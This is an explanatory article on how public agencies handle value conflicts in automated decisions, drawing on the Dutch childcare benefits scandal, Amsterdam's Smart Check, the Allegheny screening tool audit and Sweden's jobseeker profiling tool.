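# How to resolve conflicts between values when governments use AI to make decisions

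## What value conflicts in automated public decisions are

Governments use automated systems to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gives the examples of welfare agencies that use algorithms to determine who qualifies for benefits, child protection workers who use predictive models to choose which families to investigate, and judges who consult risk assessments before releasing or sentencing defendants. The public bodies that run these systems want things such as accuracy, equal treatment, privacy, speed, and reasons that the people affected can understand, but they often cannot fully achieve them all. Values conflict when every available option serves at least one of them less well than another option would.

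Some systems make the decision themselves. For example, a program may check an application against fixed conditions and issue a refusal that no official has looked at. Other systems advise a caseworker (the official who handles individual cases), who then decides about the decision subject (the person whose case it is). Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, mention a finer division in earlier research, between systems that suggest, offload or supersede a human judgement.

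A system that formally only advises can come close to making the decision in practice. The Swedish Public Employment Service uses a statistical tool that sorts jobseekers into those who need little help, those who suit a support programme and those too far from the job market for it. Caseworkers formally take the final decision. But according to *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (de Fine Licht, 2025), the agency instructs them mainly to follow the tool and gives them little room to depart from it.

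### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many advisory systems produce a risk score, which estimates how likely a case is to involve, for example, an error or fraud. The agency sets a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores above it. Amsterdam built one such system, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. It computed each applicant's score from 15 characteristics, including assets and the number of addresses on file, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

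Suppose a city receives 1,000 applications, of which 30 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of applications that are actually fraudulent, is then 3%, about the figure a committee of Amsterdam benefit recipients and advocates gave for their city. A model scores every application from 0 to 100, and the city considers two thresholds. The results below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Frauds missed (false negatives) | Honest applicants flagged (false positives) | Share of flags that are right |
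|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 | 6 | 97 | about 1 in 5 |
| 80 | 15 | 15 | 29 | about 1 in 3 |

At the lower threshold, the model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 10% of the honest applicants. Four out of five flagged people are honest, because honest applicants outnumber fraudulent ones by more than thirty to one. If 300 of the 1,000 applications were fraudulent, the same percentages would give 240 correct flags and 70 wrong ones. An official who doesn't know the base rate of fraud therefore can't tell from the model's error rates what share of flagged people are honest.

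### What counts as a value conflict

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 spares 68 honest applicants an investigation and lets nine more frauds through. An investigation in Amsterdam can involve requests for bank records, an unannounced home visit and a delay in receiving money the applicant needs, while an undetected fraud costs public money. With this model, neither threshold is better at both sparing honest applicants and catching fraud, which makes this a simple case of a value conflict. The word "available" in the definition matters because a better model might reduce both kinds of error and make the conflict smaller.

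Value conflicts differ from factual uncertainty. A city that does not know how many of its flagged applicants are honest can find out by investigating a random sample. But even if it knew every number in the table, it would still have to choose between the two thresholds.

A value conflict is different from a disagreement between people. Two officials may disagree because one of them has misread the figures, and an official working alone may still face a value conflict. But disagreement is often a sign that a value conflict exists. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the Smart Check pilot, saw the system as a step towards fairer and more transparent welfare. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it posed a risk to recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove. Better data would probably not have resolved their disagreement.

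Finally, an agency cannot choose an option that breaks the law. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that the tax administration's system for assessing childcare claims had violated European data protection law and relied on discriminatory data on citizenship, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. An agency cannot justify such a breach by the number of frauds the data helped it find. The line between a breach of law and a value conflict is unclear only where the law itself tells officials to weigh one interest against another.

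Conflicts arise at three levels. The first is policy, where elected politicians and senior officials decide whether to use a system for a given purpose. Amsterdam's Participation Council, the committee that supplied the 3% figure, raised such a conflict in March 2022 when it called on the city to stop Smart Check, which it considered a disproportionate intrusion on citizens' fundamental rights.

When they design a system, managers and engineers choose the data, the model and the threshold. The Swedish employment service could use a neural network, whose reasoning is hard to follow, or a simpler model that is easier to interpret. The network was right in 68% of cases and the simpler model in 66%. De Fine Licht points out that the agency makes hundreds of thousands of these decisions a year, so even a difference of two percentage points affects many of them.

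At the level of the individual case, a caseworker is dealing with a flagged applicant and knows something about that person that the model does not take into account. De Fine Licht similarly divides decisions into strategic, tactical and operational ones, though "operational" there refers more to the daily running of a system than to single cases. Decisions made at a higher level limit the choices of everyone below.

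### The same rule for everyone, or attention to the case

Administrators faced a version of this problem long before they had computers. The political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about street-level bureaucrats (the teachers, police officers, judges and social workers who apply public policy to particular people). In Green's account of Lipsky's work, they face an "essential paradox". They must treat everyone equally by following rules set in advance and also respond to the individual by using discretion, and doing more of one means doing less of the other.

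There are good arguments for both rules and discretion. Discretion depends on the judgement and morality of whichever official handles the file, and it allows bias and arbitrary treatment by people nobody elected. Rules have to cover situations their makers did not foresee, and public policies have many vague and competing aims that no rule can reconcile beforehand. Green cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson for the view that finding the right balance has no "objective" solution.

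Automation moves the balance towards rules. A conventional program applies criteria fixed in advance and cannot adapt when a case is unusual. Rystrøm and colleagues describe the result as a shift from street-level to system-level bureaucracy, in which discretion is built into the software and officials no longer exercise it case by case. The people who specify the system exercise that discretion once, for everybody, usually without having met anyone the decisions affect.

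One example is a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone who has been continuously unemployed for more than six months. The rule applies to all applicants alike, but it may still disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave. A caseworker with discretion could notice the reason for the gap, whereas the program has only the number of months.

Consistency is supposed to justify the shift, but not every system delivers it. Green cites research in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants did. Green also cites a series of government tools with high error rates and biases against women, minorities and people on low incomes. That assessment dates from 2022 and concerns coded rules and risk scores. A language model that can read a whole file is less tied to fixed fields, but it raises other problems.

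### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare allowance shows what happens when a rule leaves no room for the individual case. Under a 2005 law, the state paid parents an advance on part of their childcare costs and checked their claims afterwards. The tax administration interpreted the law's recovery provision as "all or nothing", so parents who could not prove the hours used or their own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith. Some owed around €30,000 for a single year, and demands could go back five years.

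The Dutch legislature had foreseen the dilemma. According to the Venice Commission, the advisory division of the Council of State warned against passing the law without a hardship clause, which would have let officials soften the law's effects. The Council for the Judiciary replied, in effect, that such a clause could lead to frequent appeals. This policy-level value conflict was between relief for individuals and a rule that is simple to administer. Parliament adopted a clause too narrow to be useful in practice.

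The algorithm helped determine whom officials examined. The tax administration used a risk model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, with citizenship as one of its many indicators. The model selected applicants of foreign origin for detailed scrutiny. After an organised fraud was discovered in 2013, politicians and the public pressed for a hard line, and an anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of the recipients it looked at were "bad". The ruinous sums came from the repayment rule and from the officials and judges who upheld it, so an unbiased model would have spread the harm more evenly but left the rule in place.

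The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it began to ask whether repayment was proportionate. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, and Verfassungsblog (2021) attributes its fall to the scandal.

The number of victims depends on who is counted. The Venice Commission cites a finding that the authorities labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019, and that 94% of these labels were unjustified. The official count is higher. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), the finance ministry's progress report on compensation, states that 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025 and that the state had recognised 43,753 as victims. Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026),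 the Dutch senate, that it had paid more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025.

Even that count is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, called the claim incorrect and incomplete in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the old postal records show only that the administration sent a standard letter, and that only a fresh assessment of every parent could establish the number.

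Palmen refused to order one, because it would be hard to carry out and would break the promise to parents that they could keep the money. Repairing the scandal has therefore created a new value conflict, between correct payments and security for people the state had already wronged. The repair is also unfinished. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, and the members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have questioned the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

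### Why lists of principles do not settle the matter

Since the late 2010s, governments and expert groups have published many lists of principles for AI. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) compares the approaches of six jurisdictions and finds that they broadly share values such as transparency, fairness and accountability, but put them into practice differently. Trade-offs remain, such as between fairness and efficiency, and technical fixes alone cannot resolve them. De Fine Licht criticizes the criteria for trustworthy AI for lacking a clear ranking. Sweden's six official principles for public administration, which include legality and efficiency, are also unranked.

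The lists leave the values unranked for good reason. A fixed order would give absurd results, since an agency that always put privacy before speed would have to accept a year's delay for the smallest gain in privacy. It would also undo the agreement that makes the lists possible, because people who all endorse fairness and efficiency disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. The lists remind officials what to look for, but they don't help an official choose between the 68% model and the 66% one.

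A philosophical difficulty underlies the missing ranking. Two values are incommensurable when no common scale measures both. Money can measure both the cost of a building and the cost of its upkeep, but we have no unit for comparing two points of accuracy with an explanation that a jobseeker can follow. De Fine Licht calls two options incommensurable if it is not determinately true that the first is better, that the second is better, or that they are equally good. (Some philosophers say that such options can be on a par, a relation distinct from equality.) Even without a common unit, a system that gains twenty points of accuracy and loses one line of explanation may be clearly better. Closer cases are harder, and public agencies face many of them.

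There are two broad kinds of answer to a value conflict. A substantive answer is a rule about which value comes first. For example, the Swedish government directed its employment service to prioritize the people furthest from the labour market. A procedural answer is a fair process whose result is accepted. De Fine Licht takes this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it pure procedural justice.

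Substantive rules are predictable, and a court can check whether an agency has followed them, but they can still be bad rules, as the Dutch repayment rule was. Procedures can bring in considerations that the rule-makers overlooked, but they also need rules about who takes part and whose objection counts. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council about Smart Check, then tested it on real applicants even though the council firmly objected. De Fine Licht combines the two approaches, using analysis to discard the inferior options and deliberation to choose among the rest. That seems right, though the hard part is knowing when analysis can't rule out any more options.

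An agency that works through a value conflict in order first identifies the values at stake and the people affected. One tool for this is value-sensitive design, a method of building those values into a technology. The agency then tests whether the conflict is real or whether a redesign would remove it, and chooses between measures of fairness that cannot all be met at once. Next it rules out inferior options, weighs the others, applies the legal test of proportionality, and puts whatever is still unresolved to deliberation and a vote. Once the system is running, a person who reviews its output in a particular case (human oversight) has to deal with the conflicts that nobody settled beforehand, unless the agency leaves them to a language model. Records, appeals and revisions come last, and the agency can learn from them that it chose badly.

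## Identifying the values at stake and the people affected

Value-sensitive design came out of research on how people use computers. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace it to a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn on responsible system design, and its name to Friedman's 1996 article. It aimed to make values a design criterion from the start, alongside usual criteria such as reliability and efficiency. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), illustrate the need for this with a system imagined by the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, which checks claims for unemployment benefit by asking applicants many personal questions and comparing the answers. People might find the system easy to use and still object that it invades their privacy.

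A value, broadly defined, is whatever a person or group considers important in life, from clean air to morning tea. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) uses a definition that is nearly as broad but focuses on ethics and morality.

### Three kinds of investigation

Designers using the method repeat and combine three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, they work out whom a system affects, which values are involved and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they interview, survey and observe the people affected, partly because what people say about a value can differ from what they do. In a technical investigation, they examine which values the system's features support or hinder and how another design would change that.

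An early project on web cookies (small files through which websites recognise a returning visitor) shows how the parts affect each other. The researchers began by splitting the concept of informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They checked two browsers against these criteria and found that in 1999, as in 1995, both accepted every cookie unless the user changed the settings. When they tested a redesigned browser, they had to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent start to accept or decline by rote. A benefits agency that asked applicants to approve every data check separately would run into the same problem.

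The best-known public project is UrbanSim, a simulation that planners use to compare land use and transport policies. Some residents cared a great deal about walkable neighbourhoods, but modelling walking requires a much finer map than modelling car traffic. Without one, the simulation could not have answered those residents' questions and would have favoured one way of travelling over another. The designers leaned towards environmental values but had committed to treating economic development even-handedly, so they scheduled regular design reviews to check that they did. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues recommend distinguishing between what a project has promised to support, what its designers personally care about, and what the people affected want.

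### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Direct stakeholders are the people and organisations that interact with a system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are everyone else it affects. In a medical records system, doctors and insurers are direct stakeholders and patients are indirect ones. Friedman and colleagues note that designers have often given patients' privacy too little thought. In public decision systems, too, the indirect stakeholders are often the people with most to lose. For example, a caseworker reads a risk score, but the person being scored may never learn that it exists.

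Once the designers have a list of groups, they write down the benefits and harms for each and identify which value each harm affects. For example, if a model flags welfare applications for investigation, a home visit affects the applicant's privacy and a delayed payment affects their material welfare. The visit also affects the applicant's children and housemates, who didn't apply for anything. Caseworkers may be blamed for errors they could not have spotted. Some people never apply because they fear an investigation, and designers can easily miss them because the agency has no file on them.

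Friedman and colleagues admit that in some designs every human being is probably an indirect stakeholder, so their rule of thumb is to give priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. Advocates should represent people who cannot easily speak for themselves, such as young children. One person can also belong to several groups, as when a planner runs UrbanSim at work and lives in the city it simulates.

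### From fair treatment to a testable requirement

Nobody can program "fair treatment" directly, so the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy, which runs from an abstract value, through norms that interpret it, to concrete design requirements. An example is the earlier rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. The following hierarchy is invented and adds a test beneath van de Poel's three levels.

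| Level | Content | What someone could contest |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fair treatment | Whether fairness should outweigh simple administration here |
| Norm | Nobody loses a benefit because of maternity leave | Fair treatment could also mean the same rule for everyone |
| Requirement | The program leaves recorded maternity leave out of the six months | Other good reasons for not working still count against the applicant |
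| Test | On 500 past applications with such leave, the program refuses nobody whose remaining gap is six months or less | The files cover only people who applied and whose leave was on record |

Suppose a woman has been out of work for nine months and spent four of them on maternity leave. The original rule excludes her. Under the new requirement, the program counts only five months, so she stays eligible. A man who spent the same four months nursing his father still has nine months counted, so the program rejects him. Whether that is fair depends on the norm the agency chose, and it could have chosen a different one.

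The same norm could also have led to a different requirement. The agency could have told the program to send every application with maternity leave to a caseworker, which would help people with unusual histories but make the result depend on which caseworker reviews the file. Choices at this level look technical, so engineers tend to make them. Writing out the hierarchy at least records these choices, so an objector can say exactly which step is wrong. If two requirements clash, designers can reinterpret a norm or look for a new technical option before they accept that the conflict is real.

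In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) break each value into criteria and then into things an assessor can check, which may be measurements, working practices or visible cues in the system. They argue that audits concentrate on bias and neglect values that are hard to quantify, such as people's ability to contest a decision. They also arrange the values in a circle, with related ones side by side and competing ones, such as privacy and explainability, on opposite sides. Some criteria cannot be met together, so Yurrita and colleagues want people from outside the technical team to help negotiate them.

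### Value dams and flows

Interviews and hierarchies can leave a design team with dozens of possible features and people who disagree about them. In 2007 Jessica Miller and colleagues published a method for narrowing the choice, called value dams and flows. Designers first remove the dams, which are features or policies that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose. They then give priority to the flows among the remaining options, which are those that a large share of stakeholders want for reasons of value.

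Miller's team developed the method for a system that let employees of a large software company share code and answer each other's questions. The survey questions were about particular features rather than about balancing privacy against trust in the abstract, which Friedman and Hendry have found less useful. For instance, employees rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply.

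Two dams concerned privacy, as employees objected to the system logging their searches and their queries. The flows concerned awareness, as many people wanted to know how often others used their contributions and how colleagues ranked the posts. The team decided that the system would not record or report who had searched for what, but would report how often people used each piece of code and let them rank content. This gave contributors most of the information they wanted without monitoring people who were looking for help. The team also worked on management policy, including whether contributions should count in annual performance reviews, because privacy protections in the software do little if managers can get round them.

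Projects have set the threshold for a dam at strong opposition from about 7 to 10% of people, but the 2017 survey by Friedman and colleagues calls the right figure an open research question. For example, if 16 of 200 employees (8%) strongly oppose a feature, a 7% threshold removes it, while a 10% threshold keeps it.

There are good reasons to let so few people block a feature, even though it looks undemocratic. An average hides how strongly people feel, so a feature that slightly pleases 90% of users and exposes the rest to serious harm can get an excellent mean score. In a voluntary system, the objectors may also stop taking part, and a code library without contributors is useless. In another project, researchers applied the method to security for heart implants and showed patients mock-ups that included a password bracelet and a tattoo carrying the password. A patient has to live with whatever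 the designers choose, so the fact that most other patients don't mind a design does little to justify it to a patient who does.

The case for heeding a minority's objection is strongest when the objectors face a grave harm that others do not share, can't avoid the system, and would be spared by an alternative that still gives most people what they need. The software company had such an alternative, but public bodies often don't. If a tenth of residents strongly oppose checks on welfare claims and another tenth strongly oppose paying claims without checks, every option faces strong opposition from a minority. An objection may also protect an unfair advantage, as when landlords oppose a register that would show tenants which landlords are overcharging.

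Relying on the overall percentage can fail the people it should protect. Among 1,000 benefit applicants, 30 might be blind. If all 30 strongly oppose an interface they cannot use, they make up 3% of the sample, below either threshold. An agency should therefore count objections within each affected group as well as overall, and read the reasons people give. It should answer a strong objection with a redesign or a public justification. Whether such an objection should be a veto is a political question for deliberation and voting.

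### Values inside the Allegheny screening tool

Agencies can also look for values in a system that already exists. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a risk model in its child welfare office since August 2016. When somebody reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate, and the model estimates the chance that the county will place the child in foster care within two years. (State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse or severe neglect.) According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county spent years preparing for the launch, including through community engagement and an ethical review.

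The reviewers, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, supported the tool. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with them that, since the tool was more accurate than current decisions, refusing to use the most accurate measure would itself raise serious ethical issues. Others had objected to the whole approach. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) recounts Virginia Eubanks's argument in her book *Automating Inequality* that such tools oversample the poor.

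Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, audited the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. The county gave them the model's weights and anonymised records of reports made between 2010 and 2014, with about 800 variables. They repeated the developers' procedure without certain kinds of data and compared the results. They also read the design documents, in which the developers called one threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". That threshold could have determined whether the tool counted a family's mental health history.

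One choice was how to present the scores. The model gives every child a score from 1 to 20, but the screener sees one result for the household, based largely on the highest score. The auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18, where only the youngest is the subject of the report. The tool could show the screener all three scores, or only the youngest child's. Under the county's rule, the family is instead labelled "high risk", and an investigation follows unless a supervisor intervenes. The county assessed every child in a household long before it had the tool, but that policy did not require it to combine the scores this way.

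Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates for individual children, but the household labels marked 33% of Black households as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Household size does not explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher than non-Black households of the same size.

A second choice was to use as much information as possible, including juvenile probation records, which appeared in 27% of reports about Black households and 9% of other reports. The auditors tested how much these records improved the model's predictions using the developers' own measure, the AUC. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the probation data lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing mental health and addiction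 records also made hardly any difference, although in some otherwise identical cases such a record had raised a person's score by up to three points.

The third value was at stake in variables that never expire. The model's inputs included whether anyone in the household had *ever* been in the county jail or eligible for certain public benefits. At least one of the benefit markers applied to 97% of reports about Black households and 80% of reports about other households. A parent cannot remove such a marker. Without the "ever" variables, the AUC was again 0.737.

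These results weaken the accuracy defence considerably. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that critics regard a record in a public programme mainly as a sign of poverty, while the tool's creators say that such data may be justified because they improve predictions. In this model, the contested data improved predictions very little. Yet removing them would not have eliminated the racial disparity. Among reports involving five or more people, the tool recommended investigation for 47.4% of Black households and 30% of other households. Retraining without the "ever" variables narrowed the gap from 17.4 points to 15.6, so most of it had other causes.

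The audit has limits. The auditors analysed a version of the tool that the county has since replaced, though they believe several of the choices survive in its successor. The county had not commented when the auditors published their findings. The AUC is an average over all cases, so a small change in it can hide larger changes among families near the cut-off. The auditors do not say whether the tool is fair, but they question its target, because foster care placements are the agency's own decisions and the tool influences them. The audit did not test value-sensitive design, because the auditors looked for values after launch, though a design team could have run the same comparisons beforehand.

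### Criticisms of the method

Critics have long complained that value-sensitive design has no ethical theory, so it can establish that residents want privacy and officials want speed, but not who is right. Friedman and colleagues accept that facts about what people want don't show what ought to happen. They respond by giving special weight to values with moral import, such as human welfare and freedom from bias, and they list these values. The later survey concedes that designers may attend to the values on the list and ignore equally important ones. Other researchers add an ethical theory of their own, as Aimee van Wynsberghe did when she used the ethics of care to design healthcare robots. A public agency can also answer part of the criticism by drawing on the law, which already ranks some values. In Allegheny, the developers debated at length how to present the scores and eventually made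 the choice themselves.

The method is also vague about who counts as a stakeholder. To prioritize people who are strongly affected, a team must already know who they are. The reply is that designers have to justify whom they include and whom they leave out. This makes an omission easier to challenge if the people left out hear about the project. Many families in Allegheny may not know that the county uses a predictive tool.

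Power is a more serious problem. At a 2016 workshop in Leiden that Friedman and Hendry helped organise, 41 researchers discussed the field's main challenges, including power. Many projects had assumed that the organisations involved would do the right thing. Later guidance advises designers to let people with little control over a system contribute with as little risk as possible. That is sensible, but people who can speak safely may still be unable to change anything, as Amsterdam's Participation Council found with Smart Check. Front-line staff in Allegheny had somewhat more influence because they could disregard a score in individual cases, but they did not choose the variables.

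Little evidence shows that the method produces better public systems than ordinary design. Its early support came from projects such as the cookie study, which showed that designers *could* build a value into software. Participants at the Leiden workshop wanted a collection of both failed and successful projects so that researchers could compare them. Recent work on Allegheny has mostly examined the tool and its purpose, and hasn't measured what a value-sensitive process would have changed.

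That work bears on the last criticism, that designers start looking for values after somebody else has defined the problem. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the screening tool with Hello Baby, another predictive model in the same county, which is part of a programme that offers families early support. The screening tool helps staff decide how much attention to give a family after an allegation. A false positive from the screening tool means an unnecessary investigation, while one from Hello Baby perhaps means an unneeded offer of help. Adjusting the screening tool's variables could not turn it into a system for offering early support.

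Data can also shape how officials understand the problem they are solving. In 2026 LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarised a study by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi of Peru's system for targeting welfare. To decide who is poor enough for support, the state first has to represent poverty as data. Cordella and Gualdi argue that AI can change how a government defines a social problem and whom it considers deserving. If designers consult people only after the categories are fixed, it is too late for those people to question the categories.

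Defenders can point out that the method doesn't require starting so late. Friedman and colleagues say that a project may begin with a value or a setting instead of a technology, and later versions extend the design to laws and working practices. A team that began with the safety of children could conclude that it needed no model. But an agency that has already bought a system seldom asks its designers whether it needs one. When the ACLU auditors reviewed proposals from people affected by the Allegheny tool, they found suggestions to improve staff hiring and training and to change state law, which a survey about the tool's features would not have covered.

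## Testing whether the conflict is real and redesigning the system

Before an agency gives up some of one value for more of another, it should check that the two really conflict. De Fine Licht recommends defining each value precisely and then asking which more fundamental value it serves. An agency should also measure what it could lose and look for options that nobody has considered.

Suppose a housing office requires six months of bank statements to check that applicants earn less than the income limit. Officials believe that protecting applicants' privacy would make decisions less accurate. If "privacy" means that no outsider sees the statements, secure storage solves the problem without affecting accuracy. If it means that the office shouldn't collect them, there may be a conflict. But accuracy matters because it helps homes go to the people who need them most, and bank statements don't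 show whether applicants live in overcrowded or damp homes.

The office can measure the loss by deciding 200 past applications again without the statements. If only three results change, the statements add little. The ACLU's auditors ran this kind of comparison in Allegheny when they removed the probation records. The office could also ask the tax authority for a yes or no on whether an applicant earns less than the limit.

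### Respecification and innovation

Van de Poel describes two ways to remove a conflict. In respecification, designers go back up the value hierarchy and reinterpret a value or norm so that the resulting requirements no longer clash. In innovation, they create a new option that meets the original requirements.

His example is biofuel. First-generation biofuels come from food crops. They reduce greenhouse gas emissions, which benefits future generations, but they compete with food production and raise food prices for people alive today. Fuel from algae or bacteria would be an innovation, but researchers were still working on it. Van de Poel therefore suggested a respecification, from "no competition with food production" to "minimise competition with food production". Second-generation biofuels meet the new requirement because they compete with food much less.

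He recommends innovation early in a project and respecification later, when designers have to choose among existing options. Public bodies have a reason to be careful with this advice, because once an agency has signed a contract, reinterpreting a value is far cheaper than developing a new option.

### When a new interpretation weakens a value

Changing the requirement from "no competition" to "minimise competition" weakens the protection for people who struggle to afford food. The new requirement sets no limit, so the least harmful fuel would pass even if every available fuel raised food prices by a third or more. Some people would still pay more for food so that emissions could fall. That may be worth it, but officials should then defend it as a trade-off.

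Measurement can't settle whether a new interpretation is faithful to the value. In a handbook chapter summarised by the Delft Design for Values Institute, Peter Kroes and van de Poel argue that making a moral value measurable requires further value judgements. Moral values lack the kind of well-tested theories that physicists use to work out how to measure physical quantities. Kroes and van de Poel suggest that technical codes and standards could help people agree on reasonable measures.

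When an agency reinterprets what a value requires, it can test the new requirement by finding a case that the old one ruled out and the new one allows. If the people the value protects are as well protected in that case as before, the old requirement was stricter than it needed to be, and the reinterpretation is legitimate. If they are less well protected, the agency has traded away part of the value and must justify the loss. Officials should also ask whether they would have accepted the new interpretation if it had favoured an option they disliked.

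For example, the housing office might replace "we collect no financial data" with "we receive only a yes or no about income". The office would then learn one fact about an applicant, but what they buy and whom they pay would stay private. If the original requirement was meant to protect those things, the change passes. The biofuel change fails because some families pay more for food than the original requirement allowed.

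### The Swedish profiling tool

The Swedish employment service's profiling tool seems to pose a conflict between accuracy and explanation. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) examines the version in use before April 2023, drawing on agency documents and 15 interviews with managers and officials. The agency refused the researchers access to the model, citing the risk of manipulation and cyberattacks.

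The tool helps decide who joins Prepare and Match, a programme in which jobseekers receive training or guidance from a provider they choose. The government ordered the tool in 2019 because it wanted more consistent and accurate assessments, and so a more efficient use of resources. A neural network trained on 1.1 million past profiles estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. The system then combines this estimate with how long the person has been unemployed and applies thresholds, which the agency adjusts to its budget and targets.

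Caseworkers must contact a special group within the agency to override a negative recommendation. They also have instructions not to change the automatically generated text of the decision. They don't see the estimated chance of finding work, so they can't recognise a borderline case. Among the long-term unemployed, people with chances of 5% and 45% both count as too far from the job market, although 45% is close to the threshold. The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* describes the recommendation as one component of an officer's comprehensive assessment.

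### What the accuracy figures measure

The agency also tried simpler models. One was linear, meaning it adds up a separate contribution from each factor. Another combined six linear models with a decision tree, which sorts people using a series of questions. Berman and colleagues report the following figures.

| Model or rule | Accuracy | What it predicts or does |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with thresholds | 68% | Predicts whether someone will be in work after six months |
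| Linear model | 66% | Predicts how long unemployment will last |
| Decision tree with six linear models | 74% | Predicts how long unemployment will last |
| Random baseline | 57% | Recommends support at random |
| Support for everyone | 82% | Treats every jobseeker as needing support |

Berman and colleagues conclude that a simpler model could be at least as accurate as the network. De Fine Licht also treats the figures as comparable. If they were, the agency could use the 74% model to gain explainability without losing accuracy. But the simpler models predict something different from the network. The agency could convert a predicted length of unemployment into a six-month forecast, but Berman and colleagues don't report that it did.

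The network's score also depends on the budget. Out of every 1,000 jobseekers in the agency's data, about 820 were still unemployed after six months, so supporting everyone would score 82%. The tool identified about 67% of them, or 550 people. Including its false positives, this implies about 600 recommendations for support. With that many, even a perfect model would miss 220 people who needed support, so it would score 78%. Berman and colleagues report no such limit for the simpler models.

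The agency therefore can't conclude from these figures that explainability lowers accuracy by two points, or that it doesn't lower accuracy at all. To find out, it could run all three models on the same past cases, with the same outcome to predict and the same number of recommendations. It should also compare results within groups. The network's accuracy was only one point above the random baseline for jobseekers with disabilities (81% against 80%), but 12 points above it for young people (56% against 44%), so young people would have more to lose if a simpler model were less accurate.

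In Berman and colleagues' study, caseworkers identified 10% of the jobseekers who became long-term unemployed. De Fine Licht misreports this as traditional caseworker methods being 10% accurate at predicting long-term unemployment. The linear model identified about 60% of these jobseekers, but it also wrongly flagged about 15% of the others, compared with 3% for caseworkers. The agency has published no comparison between caseworkers and the neural network.

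Berman and colleagues see no apparent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in the Swedish case, but they regard the general question as open. Their finding fits earlier work by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. They cite her points that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build and that many organisations lack analysts who can build them. An agency may therefore have to pay more for a model it can explain, even if that model is no less accurate.

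De Fine Licht suggests that the agency could have reasons to keep the neural network even if a simpler model were more accurate. One is that the government wants agencies to adopt AI, and a linear model may not count as AI. This reason is weak, because adopting AI is supposed to improve accuracy and efficiency. A better reason is that neural networks have outperformed linear models elsewhere and might do so here in future. The agency could check this by repeating the comparison.

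### Why the explanations were unreliable

The agency tried to keep the network and explain its results afterwards using LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of one person's data and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple model to the results and presents the factors that matter most in that model. Caseworkers see ten factors and jobseekers see four. In one letter, the four factors were how long the person had been unemployed, their unemployment history, city and working time. The letter didn't show whether each factor had counted for or against the person.

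Earlier research found that LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction. It can also list reasons for the opposite result, because its simple model only approximates the network. Berman and colleagues relied on this research and could not test LIME on the Swedish network, so de Fine Licht's later statement that the explanations "proved unstable" goes further than the evidence. Berman and colleagues did find that the Swedish agency had programmed the list of factors so that the length of unemployment always came first, even though the letter presented the factors as specific to the jobseeker.

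Instability partly depends on how developers set up the method. *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness* (2020) describes a neural network whose developers tuned LIME to give similar explanations for the same client. LIME became less stable when it fit each case more closely, but the developers found settings they considered good enough for both fit and stability. However, a stable explanation can still be wrong.

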